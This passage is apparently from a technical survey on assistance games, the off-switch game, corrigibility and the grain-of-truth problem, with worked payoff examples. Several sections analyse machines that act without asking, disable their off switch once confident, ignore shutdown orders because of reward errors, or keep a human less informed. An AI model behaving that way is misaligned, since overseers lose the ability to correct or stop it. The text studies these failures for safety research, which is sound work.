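Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. A human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the machine's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The machine sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

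If the machine's posterior mean for θ is m, its expected payoff is 90m from making clips, 50 from making both and 90(1 − m) from making staples. It should make clips if m is above 5/9, staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each if m is in between.

Suppose first that the human ignores the machine and makes whatever she values most. She makes two clips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below, and she is willing to make one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. If she makes two clips, a machine that expects this behaviour will make 90 clips, because its posterior mean for θ is then 3/4. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each.

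But the human can now do better. If we count the machine's output as well as her own, making two clips is worth 92θ to her, making one of each is worth 51, and making two staples is worth 92(1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples gives her 0.02 less immediately. But it teaches the machine that she likes both items about equally, which raises the value of the machine's output from 45.9 to 50.

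The machine's responses are still best after this change. Two clips now imply a mean of about 0.78, and one of each implies a mean of 0.5. The strategies and beliefs therefore form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, with an expected value of

$$2\int_{51/92}^{1}92\,\theta\,d\theta+51\times\frac{10}{92}\approx 63.73+5.54=69.27$$

If the machine knew θ from the start, the value would rise only to 69.28.

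The game has a second equilibrium in which the human never makes one of each. If she did, the machine would take it as a sign that she strongly prefers clips, and would make 90 of them. Making one of each would then be worth 1 + 90θ to her, which is less than the 92θ she gets from two clips when θ is above 1/2, and less than the 92(1 − θ) she gets from two staples when it is below. Because she never tries it, the machine's belief is never corrected, as with the user's belief in the pooling equilibrium. This equilibrium is worth 92 × 3/4 = 69.00.

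The intuitive criterion rejects the second equilibrium. Only a human with θ between 0.446 and 0.554 could gain by making one of each, and a machine that knew θ was in that range would make 50 of each. But the criterion can't reject a third equilibrium, with the signals reversed. The human makes two staples when she wants clips and two clips when she wants staples, and the machine interprets them that way. Her two items are the wrong kind, but that matters little because the machine makes 90 of the right kind. She still makes one of each when θ is near 1/2, so every action occurs and Bayes' rule determines every belief. This equilibrium is worth 68.28.

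As in the stag hunt, equilibrium alone doesn't select the best joint behaviour, even though both players here want the same thing. To get from 69.00 to 69.27, the human has to start making one of each and the machine has to start interpreting that choice correctly, and neither change helps without the other.

An *optimal policy pair* is a pair of strategies with the highest value of J. This is a stronger requirement than equilibrium because it also compares the pair with those that differ in both strategies. When the players share a payoff, every optimal pair is an equilibrium, since a player who gained by changing strategy alone would raise J, which is already at its highest. But the second and third equilibria are not optimal pairs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. They distinguish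 this from solving the game in practice, where the human and machine may not have coordinated at all.

### Learning the goal in one step

A machine that assumes its user isn't teaching can become impossible to steer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a block-building task. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds one more, then the robot does the same. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

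Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if she were building alone. If she wants the wide shape, she must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she can start with either block, so she places it at the side half the time. With a prior probability b for the wide shape, a block at the side gives the robot a posterior of

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b is below 1/3, this posterior is below 1/2, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. So she can't get the wide shape whatever she does. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes she never makes a mistake.

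Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot reason one round further. A human who wants the tall shape can choose either block, but the top one leaves the robot in no doubt about her goal, so she should prefer it. The robot can then infer that a human who chooses the side block wants the wide shape. It becomes certain after one move, whatever its prior.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round produces an optimal equilibrium in every game that meets two conditions. No two goals can share a best human action, and the human must do as well by taking these best actions as she would if the robot already knew her goal. The computing time grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The paperclip game fails both conditions, because it has only three human actions for infinitely many values of θ, and teaching the robot leaves the human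 slightly worse off. They tested the method by calculating posteriors for the block task over a range of priors and levels of rationality, which checks the mathematics but doesn't show how people behave.

### If the human doesn't play her half

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both halves of an optimal pair is "clearly infeasible", but suggest that the calculation could help train people as teachers. Their experiment used simulated humans. In the first half of each run, the human steered a robot around a grid, and in the second half the robot moved on its own from a random position. A human who ignored the robot's need to learn went straight to the best square and stayed there. A human who was teaching visited several good areas, and the robot then inferred her preferences more accurately. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, teaching did better on every measure.

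How much it matters if people don't teach depends on the game. The following averages are for paperclips and staples:

| Human | Machine | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Reads one of each as near-indifference | 69.27 |
| Always makes her favourite item | Reads one of each as near-indifference | 69.00 |
| Teaches | Reads one of each as a strong wish for clips | 68.73 |
| Always makes her favourite item | Ignores her and makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
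| Reverses the signals | Reads them the usual way | 23.87 |

A human who never teaches loses only 0.27, so a designer can safely give the machine its strategy from the best equilibrium as long as people make what they like. Only a human who uses the reversed signals does very badly, and it is hard to see why anyone would start using them with a new machine.

The block task is less forgiving. Suppose 20% of users want the wide shape and the robot's prior is correct. The table gives the share of tasks that end in the wrong shape:

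| Users | Robot that assumes no teaching | Robot that assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Teach | 20% | 0% |
| Don't teach | 20% | 40% |

If users don't teach, half of those who want the tall shape will put the first block at the side, and the robot that assumes teaching will misread that half. At this prior, that robot does better than the other one only if fewer than a quarter of the users who want the tall shape start at the side. At a prior of 1%, the proportion must be below 1 in 99.

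Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot that assumes users are teaching it gives them more control, even if its model of them is wrong. This is true for users who know how the robot interprets their actions, because they can always get either shape. Someone who works with the robot every day will probably learn how it interprets them, but a first-time user may not. A designer should therefore measure how users behave before choosing which robot to build.

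### An assistance game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one, based on the video game Minecraft, that has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and only the human can see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect change.

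Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human and search for the assistant's best response to it, rather than for an equilibrium. Fixing the human model turns the game into a single-agent POMDP. They therefore seek a guarantee that a designer who controls only the assistant can obtain, and that guarantee depends on how well the model fits real people.

PPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the signalling experiments, barely worked. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest this was because the assistant had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, from very noisy rewards. Early in training most of its changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

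AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the human's next action and the probability of each block type at each position. The search uses these predictions to estimate each action's reward. The block probabilities approximate a posterior over the plan, although the network learns to produce them from practice games and never explicitly applies Bayes' rule.

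With a simulated human that imitates real players, the results on new houses were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because such an assistant might earn more reward by preventing the human from building.

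They also compared several models of the human with recordings of five people, who built houses in 18 sessions. A lower prediction error means that the model was better at predicting what people did next:

| Model of the human | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
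| Imitates people | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The human models closest to perfect rationality predict real people worst. Pure imitation predicts single actions well, but its small errors accumulate and it builds too slowly. A model that combines imitation with planning matches people in both single actions and building speed, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant.

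They then tested that assistant with real players. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 on average, an expert human assistant 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate the expert 1.7. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. If a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed other blocks with the same mistake.

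This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant even if nobody computes an equilibrium or asks users to teach. It is weaker evidence that assistance games work better than the usual ways of training AI assistants. The imitating assistant had only nine sessions with the expert to learn from, after general training on simulated play. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings, because they found it hard to apply to single moves in this game. They outline an assistance game for chatbots in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it, but they report no results.

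### Several providers with goals of their own

An assistance game assumes that the machine has the same payoff as the human. A company that sells an assistant may instead want to promote certain products or opinions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether a user can still do well if several such companies compete for her.

Each provider first commits to a rule for how its AI will converse, as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. The user observes these rules, then decides how to use the AIs and what action to take. Every player receives a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on the user's action a and the state of the world y.

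The condition, which Collina and colleagues call *approximate market alignment*, is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs is close to the user's. There must be weights w_i that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

$$\left|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u_A(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } y$$

Here U_i is provider i's payoff and u_A is the user's. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a doctor chooses between three drugs, each made by a different company with its own medical AI. Each company values the patient's health as the doctor does, but gets an extra 0.3 if she prescribes its drug. Averaged over the three companies, the extra payoff is 0.1 whichever drug she chooses. The constant c cancels it, so ε is 0 even though each AI is biased. If one company has no AI, the extra payoff averaged over the other two is 0.15 for each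 of their drugs and 0 for the third drug, so the smallest possible ε is 0.075.

The strongest theorem applies when the user evaluates all the AIs and then uses only the best one. In every Nash equilibrium among the providers, her expected payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned AI would give her. With all three drug companies present, she loses nothing, and with two she loses at most 0.15.

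To see why, suppose she were getting less than that. Any provider could then attract her by switching to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each provider's payoff is at least as high under the current outcome as it would be after the switch, and so is the weighted average of their payoffs. That average is within ε of the user's own payoff, up to the constant, so the current outcome can be at most 2ε worse for her, which contradicts the assumption.

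The bound holds in every equilibrium, so it protects the user whichever one the providers reach. But Nash equilibrium only requires that no provider can gain by switching alone, so the bound doesn't cover providers that agree among themselves to keep their AIs biased.

Two other theorems cover a user who consults all the AIs. One gives the same bound if a perfectly aligned AI could always lead her to her best action. The other allows her to make mistakes and requires only that her information and the AIs' information overlap in a certain way, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. With two actions and a 1% chance that the conversation fails to converge, reducing just one of the guarantee's error terms to 0.1 takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ rounds of conversation.

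Collina and colleagues tested the alignment condition by giving a language model 100 differently worded prompts and treating each as a separate AI. The best weighted average had about 52% less error than the best single AI on 1,000 ethical scenarios, and about 71% less on film ratings. A simple average did poorly, so the weights matter. The "human" in the ethical scenarios was a language model, but the film ratings came from people. In opinion surveys, the best combination of nine language models also matched individual respondents better than any one model did. These tests measure average squared error, while the condition limits the largest error for any action and state. A combination with low average error could therefore still be badly wrong in the case where a provider has most to gain.

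The researchers also simulated a simplified version of the competition, with up to six providers, about three to five states and three to nine actions. Each AI sent a single message. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound and was usually well above it. Adding providers tended to help, and in most cases going from one to two made a significant difference.

The theorem requires the user to correctly judge how well each AI would serve her. If a biased AI can persuade her during the evaluation that it is the best, she may not choose a provider that switches to honest advice, and the argument for the bound no longer works.

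## Working out when an agent should let itself be switched off

A machine in an assistance game does better if it learns what its user wants, and one way to learn is to let her stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this to a single decision. A machine is considering an action that is worth U to a human. She knows U, which may be positive or negative, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. Both players receive the same payoff. The machine moves first and can:

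- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which pays U
- switch itself off, which pays 0
- wait, by telling her its plan and letting her either allow the action, which pays U, or switch the machine off, which pays 0

### Why waiting pays

If the human judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the machine off when U is negative. Waiting therefore pays max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Since this is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than the average of either:

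$$E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(E[U],0)$$

The right-hand side is the best the machine can do without her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The 4 that waiting adds over acting is the value of her information, just as the boat buyer's survey was worth 4.6 because it could change what he did.

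This depends on her decision being connected to U. If a power cut might stop the machine regardless of U, and the action went ahead with probability q, waiting would be worth q × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A machine that models its user as a random part of the environment therefore has no reason to wait for her.

In one perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the machine waits and she then judges correctly. The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which she vows to switch the machine off no matter what it proposes, so it acts without asking. Her vow is an empty threat, like the seller's vow to sink the boat, so sequential rationality rules this equilibrium out.

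### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose she judges correctly with probability a, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

$$0.6\times 10a-0.4\times 10(1-a)=10a-4$$

Acting is worth 2, and waiting is worth more than that only if she is right more than 60% of the time. If she is right 55% of the time, waiting is worth 1.5, so the machine acts without asking.

If p is the machine's probability that the action is good and a is the probability that the person judges it correctly, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10(p + a − 1). Waiting is therefore better only if a is greater than p. A machine that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who is right more than 99% of the time. A machine that is certain of +10 gains nothing by asking a perfect judge and loses by asking anyone else.

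People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also study a human who allows the action with a probability π(U) that rises smoothly with U. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ is the rate at which π rises, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow U. The second is the machine's expected loss if she overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The first term is small because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's choices are poor evidence of whether it is driving well.

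A designer could try to keep the machine deferential by making it permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions available, since it still has to pick one to propose.

### The off switch as a signalling game

The original game takes the machine's belief about U as given. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, recast it as a Bayesian game using Harsanyi's method. But their irrational human always picks the worse option, and their machine never learns her preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object to both features and add a stage in which the human communicates. They define a solution explicitly as a perfect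 Bayesian equilibrium. The human is the sender and holds the private information:

1. Nature draws her type, which consists of her utility for every option and the random errors in her choices.
2. She sends a message, which is a list of choices she has made between pairs of options.
3. The machine updates its belief about her utility by Bayes' rule. It then implements a new option, keeps the status quo or defers to her.
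4. If it defers, she chooses between the new option and the status quo.

In equilibrium, the machine's decision depends on whether she makes errors and whether the machine is uncertain about her utility:

| Human | Machine certain of her utility | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is optimal |
| Errs at random | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the posterior and the error rate |

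These results match those for the simpler game. The signalling adds less than it seems to, because each type can send only one message in this version. The human therefore has no choice at step 2, and the machine's choice at step 3 is an ordinary single-agent decision.

Benavoli and colleagues also let the human choose her message, and claim that honesty is always best because she and the machine share the payoff. This is clear if she never errs, since an uncertain machine then defers whatever she says and she picks the better option. The claim is less clear when she can err, because the machine may decide without her. In the paperclip game, a human who slightly preferred staples did better by making one of each, although she and the machine shared the payoff there too. The researchers acknowledge one exception, which is that a human who knows that a random error is about to affect her choice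 may do best by misleading the machine.

A machine is less likely to defer if asking has a cost. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, the machine gives probability p to +10, and the human always judges correctly. Waiting for the human then has an expected payoff 10(1 − p) higher than acting. If a question costs 0.5, the machine stops asking once p is above 0.95, and a machine that is certain never asks. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise the machine for using their time.

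They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone choices as the message. A machine that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred. This was inevitable, because such a machine acts as if it were certain, and this human makes errors. Machines that used three approximations to the posterior did defer, and their decisions differed little. That similarity is more useful to a designer, since it suggests that a rough posterior may be good enough.

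### Options the human can't compare

A human's limited abilities can also be modelled without random error. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she can't tell two options apart when their values differ by less than some threshold, and that she then names both. Above the threshold she never errs, so even a machine that is certain loses nothing by deferring, but below it such a machine shouldn't defer. For an uncertain machine, the payoff from deferring becomes a pair of numbers. The designer can have the machine compare its alternatives with the lower number, which is cautious, or with the higher, which is optimistic, and this choice can determine whether the machine defers.

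People may also find options hard to compare because they care about more than one thing. In a December 2025 follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon look at what happens when a machine learns from people who had to choose anyway. Suppose an immediate refund scores 10 points higher than the status quo on customer goodwill and 10 points lower on cost. An employee's weight on goodwill averages 0.55 but varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She chooses the refund whenever that weight is above 0.5, which is about 69% of the time. A machine that assumes she has one fixed utility will treat the other 31% of her choices as errors. If it is also certain of that utility, it won't defer to her.

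Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person say that neither option is better, and having the machine learn a separate utility for each thing she cares about. They show that if she never errs, no alternative dominates deferring, meaning that none is better on every utility. This is weaker than showing that deferring is optimal, because acting may be undominated too.

Even the weaker result seems to require the machine to compare its options case by case. Suppose an action is equally likely to score +10 on goodwill and −1 on cost, or −1 on goodwill and +10 on cost. The human can't rank it against the status quo in either case, and the model assumes that she then keeps the status quo, which scores 0 on both. Acting averages +4.5 on both, so a machine that compares average payoffs would act without asking, even though the human makes no errors.

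### When the machine knows things the human doesn't

In the games so far, the human can see everything that matters about the proposed action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the shared payoff and a fully rational human. In their main example, an assistant has code that would delete some files. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

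| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. She should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from agreeing is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is 1.

In the best pair of strategies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits with modern code. The human again refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

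Garber and colleagues leave perfect Bayesian equilibrium to future work, but this pair passes the three-step check. When the assistant waits, the human infers by Bayes' rule that the code is modern, so her responses are best. Running legacy code is worth 1 to the assistant, while waiting with it would be worth −0.5, because she would agree if she were on version 2.0. Always waiting fails the check because the assistant would do better by running legacy code.

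A worse equilibrium also exists, in which the assistant waits when the code is legacy and switches itself off when the code is modern. The human then agrees on 1.0 and refuses on 2.0, for an expected payoff of 0.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no relevant information of its own, some optimal pair of strategies has it always wait for the human's decision, even if she doesn't know everything. If the human has no relevant information of her own, some optimal pair has the assistant never wait. Full communication produces the same two cases. If the assistant can tell her the type of code, it can always wait, and if she tells it her version instead, it never needs to wait. The payoff rises to 2 either way.

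Between these extremes, more information can reduce deference. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human sees only the first digit, the best possible result is 1, which the assistant achieves by always waiting. If she sees the full version number, the best possible result is 4/3, but the assistant has to run one type of code without asking to achieve it, because always waiting would give only 7/6. More communication can also reduce deference. In one family of games, the assistant goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when a single possible message is added.

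These problems can arise even if the human is bad at interpreting the assistant's behaviour. In the original example, a human who ignores what a request reveals would still refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, and the assistant's best response would still be to run legacy code without asking. Giving such a human more information can even lower the expected payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

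Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about. If it does, she loses the chance to object when the assistant doesn't ask. This is a concern even though both players want the same thing and the human's own payoffs are higher when the assistant doesn't ask.

### Deference that fades with learning

A machine that defers because it is uncertain will defer less as it learns. With payoffs of ±10, its options change as follows:

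| Probability that the action is good | Act | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

By the last row, the machine no longer waits for the judge who is right 95% of the time. Even at 0.60, it may not wait if it has another source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a machine might disable its off switch, study that source and then decide for itself. If the source revealed U exactly, this would be worth 6, compared with 5.5 from asking.

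The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this behaviour is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues defended it in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), proving that if the machine's posterior is correct, the human is on average no worse off when it departs from their instructions. On that view, a machine that has learned enough should stop asking, as an experienced employee does. The disagreement is mostly about whether designers can rely on a correct posterior.

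### A wrong prior or reward model

Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error can make a machine ignore a human's instructions. A parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the machine's reward function makes it calculate the risky action as worth 2 + 52θ. It then takes that action whatever she says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and she loses 50 each time, which contributes −2.5 to her average. The other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, because she can't gain more than 2 in any of them, so her average is negative whatever instructions she gives.

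Letting her order a shutdown after the machine has started on the risky action doesn't help. The faulty machine expects 2 or 54 from continuing, depending on θ, and 0 from stopping, so it can correctly treat her order as evidence about θ and still ignore it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states a broader no-go result for agents that simply maximise expected reward given their beliefs. The result covers cases where shutdown earns 0 forever and the reward function gives positive rewards even in states that people consider catastrophic.

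One possible reply is that the machine should doubt its own reward function. Suppose the faulty machine assigns a 1% probability to a sign error and assumes that the human orders a shutdown by mistake once in 200 times. Before the order, it puts the probability that continuing will lower her payoff by 50 at 0.5%. The order raises that probability to about 50%. Continuing now has an expected payoff of about −11, so the machine shuts down.

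This works only for errors that the designer thought to include. Carey argues that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable. He also describes a failure that a simple test would miss, in which a machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. The machine would still score perfectly on a test of whether it predicts the human's choices, because it records the human as choosing the same action every time.

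### Building obedience in

Carey also considers a machine with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders. The human can ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it does anything else. This gets her 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

The rule fails if the machine can avoid situations in which the human could order it to shut down. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would have received by continuing is better, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button will make the machine avoid it. Carey concludes that designers need a small, verified shutdown module that can override the rest of the system, and that the system must have no incentive to remove the module, even if the system's prior or reward function is wrong. He thinks such a system could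 be described as an assistance game but doesn't construct one.

The December paper by Benavoli and colleagues proposes a different way to build in obedience, using a *lexicographic* utility that compares options first by whether they follow a shutdown order and uses task value only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh an order, whereas eleven further tasks worth 10 each would outweigh a fixed bonus of 100 for following it. The designer specifies the first comparison directly, so errors in what the machine learns about tasks can't affect it.

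However, in this model the human gives the order before the machine moves, so it doesn't cover Carey's machine, which prevents the human from giving one. Strict priority also causes trouble when compliance is uncertain, since the smallest increase in the chance of complying outranks any amount of useful work. Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for rules such as "do not kill", which might stop a machine from ever driving a car. They argue that shutdown orders are clearer and that other safeguards can handle the consequences of a shutdown, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off.

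Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, specify the behaviour they want without assuming anything about the machine's beliefs. The machine must shut down whenever the human asks. It must ensure that she is *vigilant*, meaning that she asks whenever, given what she knows, continuing would be worse for her than a shutdown. It must also be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down leaves her with an expected utility of at least 0. Together these conditions guarantee her an expected utility of at least 0, because she stops the machine whenever continuing looks worse than a shutdown, and a shutdown gives her at least that much.

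A vigilant human may still stop the machine too often. In the ±10 game, suppose she blocks every bad action and also 80% of the good ones. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, and acting without asking is worth 2. A machine that maximises expected payoff will therefore bypass her, while one that meets Carey and Everitt's conditions will wait. Waiting lowers her average payoff by 0.8 but lets her stop the machine if its probabilities are wrong.

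## Giving the agent a prior that includes the other agents

In the assistance and off-switch games, the machine's prior covers what the human wants. An agent that plays against other learning agents also needs a prior over their strategies, but the agents described so far can't include agents like themselves in that prior. For example, a level-3 agent has no model of another level-3 agent, and AIXI has no hypothesis that contains another AIXI.

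A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight, however small, to the strategies that the other players actually follow. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses of agents whose priors give positive weight to every strategy in the class. If such a class exists, any number of these agents can interact without any of them having ruled out the others' strategies.

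### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The name comes from work by two game theorists, Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. Their theorem is about players who repeat the same game forever, and it has five conditions:

- Each player knows its own payoffs and sees what everyone did after each round.
- Each player cares less about later rounds than about earlier ones, by a fixed discount factor.
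- Each player has a prior over the others' strategies, treats their choices of strategy as independent, and updates by Bayes' rule.
- Each player follows a strategy that maximises its expected payoff, given its beliefs.
- Each player's prior contains a grain of truth.

For any ε > 0, the players then almost surely play, from some time on, approximately as in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

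The players don't need to know one another's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. This seems to support Kadane and Larkey's proposal to give a player only a prior over what the others will do. Such players can still end up near an equilibrium because they learn to predict one another.

A small weight on B's true strategy is enough for this. If A gives that strategy weight w, then A's predicted probability for any sequence of B's moves is at least w times the true probability, because the prediction is a weighted average over strategies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, express this as an upper bound of 1/w on the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one.

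Let $d_t$ be A's prediction error in round t. It is the average, under B's true strategy, of the natural logarithm of the true probability of B's move divided by the predicted probability. It is zero only when the prediction is exactly right. Logarithms of ratios add up from round to round, so the limit on the ratio becomes a limit on the total error:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}E[d_t]\ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

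If w is 0.01, the total expected error over the whole infinite game is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.) Suppose B always hunts stag. Each round in which A gives stag a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the total. This can therefore happen in at most six rounds, however long they play.

The bound doesn't limit when those six rounds come. It also becomes very loose for complicated strategies. If A weights strategies by program length, as AIXI does, a strategy that takes 1,000 bits to write down gets a weight of about 2^−1000. The limit is then 693 nats, which allows 1,000 rounds of predictions no better than a coin flip.

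The theorem also depends on the game going on forever. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition doesn't guarantee approximate equilibrium play when the horizon is long but finite.

Another limitation is that the theorem covers only what the players actually do. Suppose two players cooperate every day because each believes that the other would respond to a betrayal by never cooperating again. If those beliefs are wrong, neither player finds out, because neither ever betrays the other. The theorem guarantees only that their play matches an equilibrium in which the threats are real. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium would also require each player to be right about how the other would respond to a betrayal.

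### A class that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer's own example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Take these payoffs for each round, and let each round count 60% as much as the one before:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The class contains a strategy $g_n$ for every round $n$. A player who follows $g_{10}$ cooperates up to round 9 and defects from round 10 on, but if the other player defects earlier, it responds by defecting forever. The class also contains $g_\infty$, which never defects first.

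Suppose both players have cooperated for eight rounds. A thinks that B is following $g_{10}$ with probability q and otherwise $g_\infty$. From round 9 on, A's plans are worth:

| A's plan | If B follows $g_{10}$ | If B follows $g_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| Defect from round 9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Defect from round 10 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Cooperate unless B defects | 3.9 | 7.5 |

A should keep cooperating ($g_\infty$) if q is below about 0.28, and otherwise defect from round 9 ($g_9$). Either way, A's best response is in the class.

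This holds for every prior over the class. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so A should too. Until then, A only chooses when to defect first. Two Bayesian players whose priors give some weight to every $g_n$ therefore both have a grain of truth. They either cooperate forever or, from some round on, both defect forever.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding just one strategy, tit-for-tat, to the priors breaks this property. A player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. If A is nearly sure that B is doing this, A's best plan with these payoffs is to alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next. That is worth 7.8, compared with 7.5 for cooperating throughout and 6.5 for always defecting. But the alternating strategy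 is neither tit-for-tat nor any $g_n$, so if B reasons the same way, both players will follow a strategy that neither prior includes.

A designer with a small class can check for this by working out the best responses to priors over the class and seeing whether the class contains them. If some are missing, adding them creates new possible beliefs, whose best responses may also be outside the class.

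### Why larger classes fail

In matching pennies, A and B each show heads or tails. A wins 1 if the coins match, B wins 1 if they don't, and the loser gets 0. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

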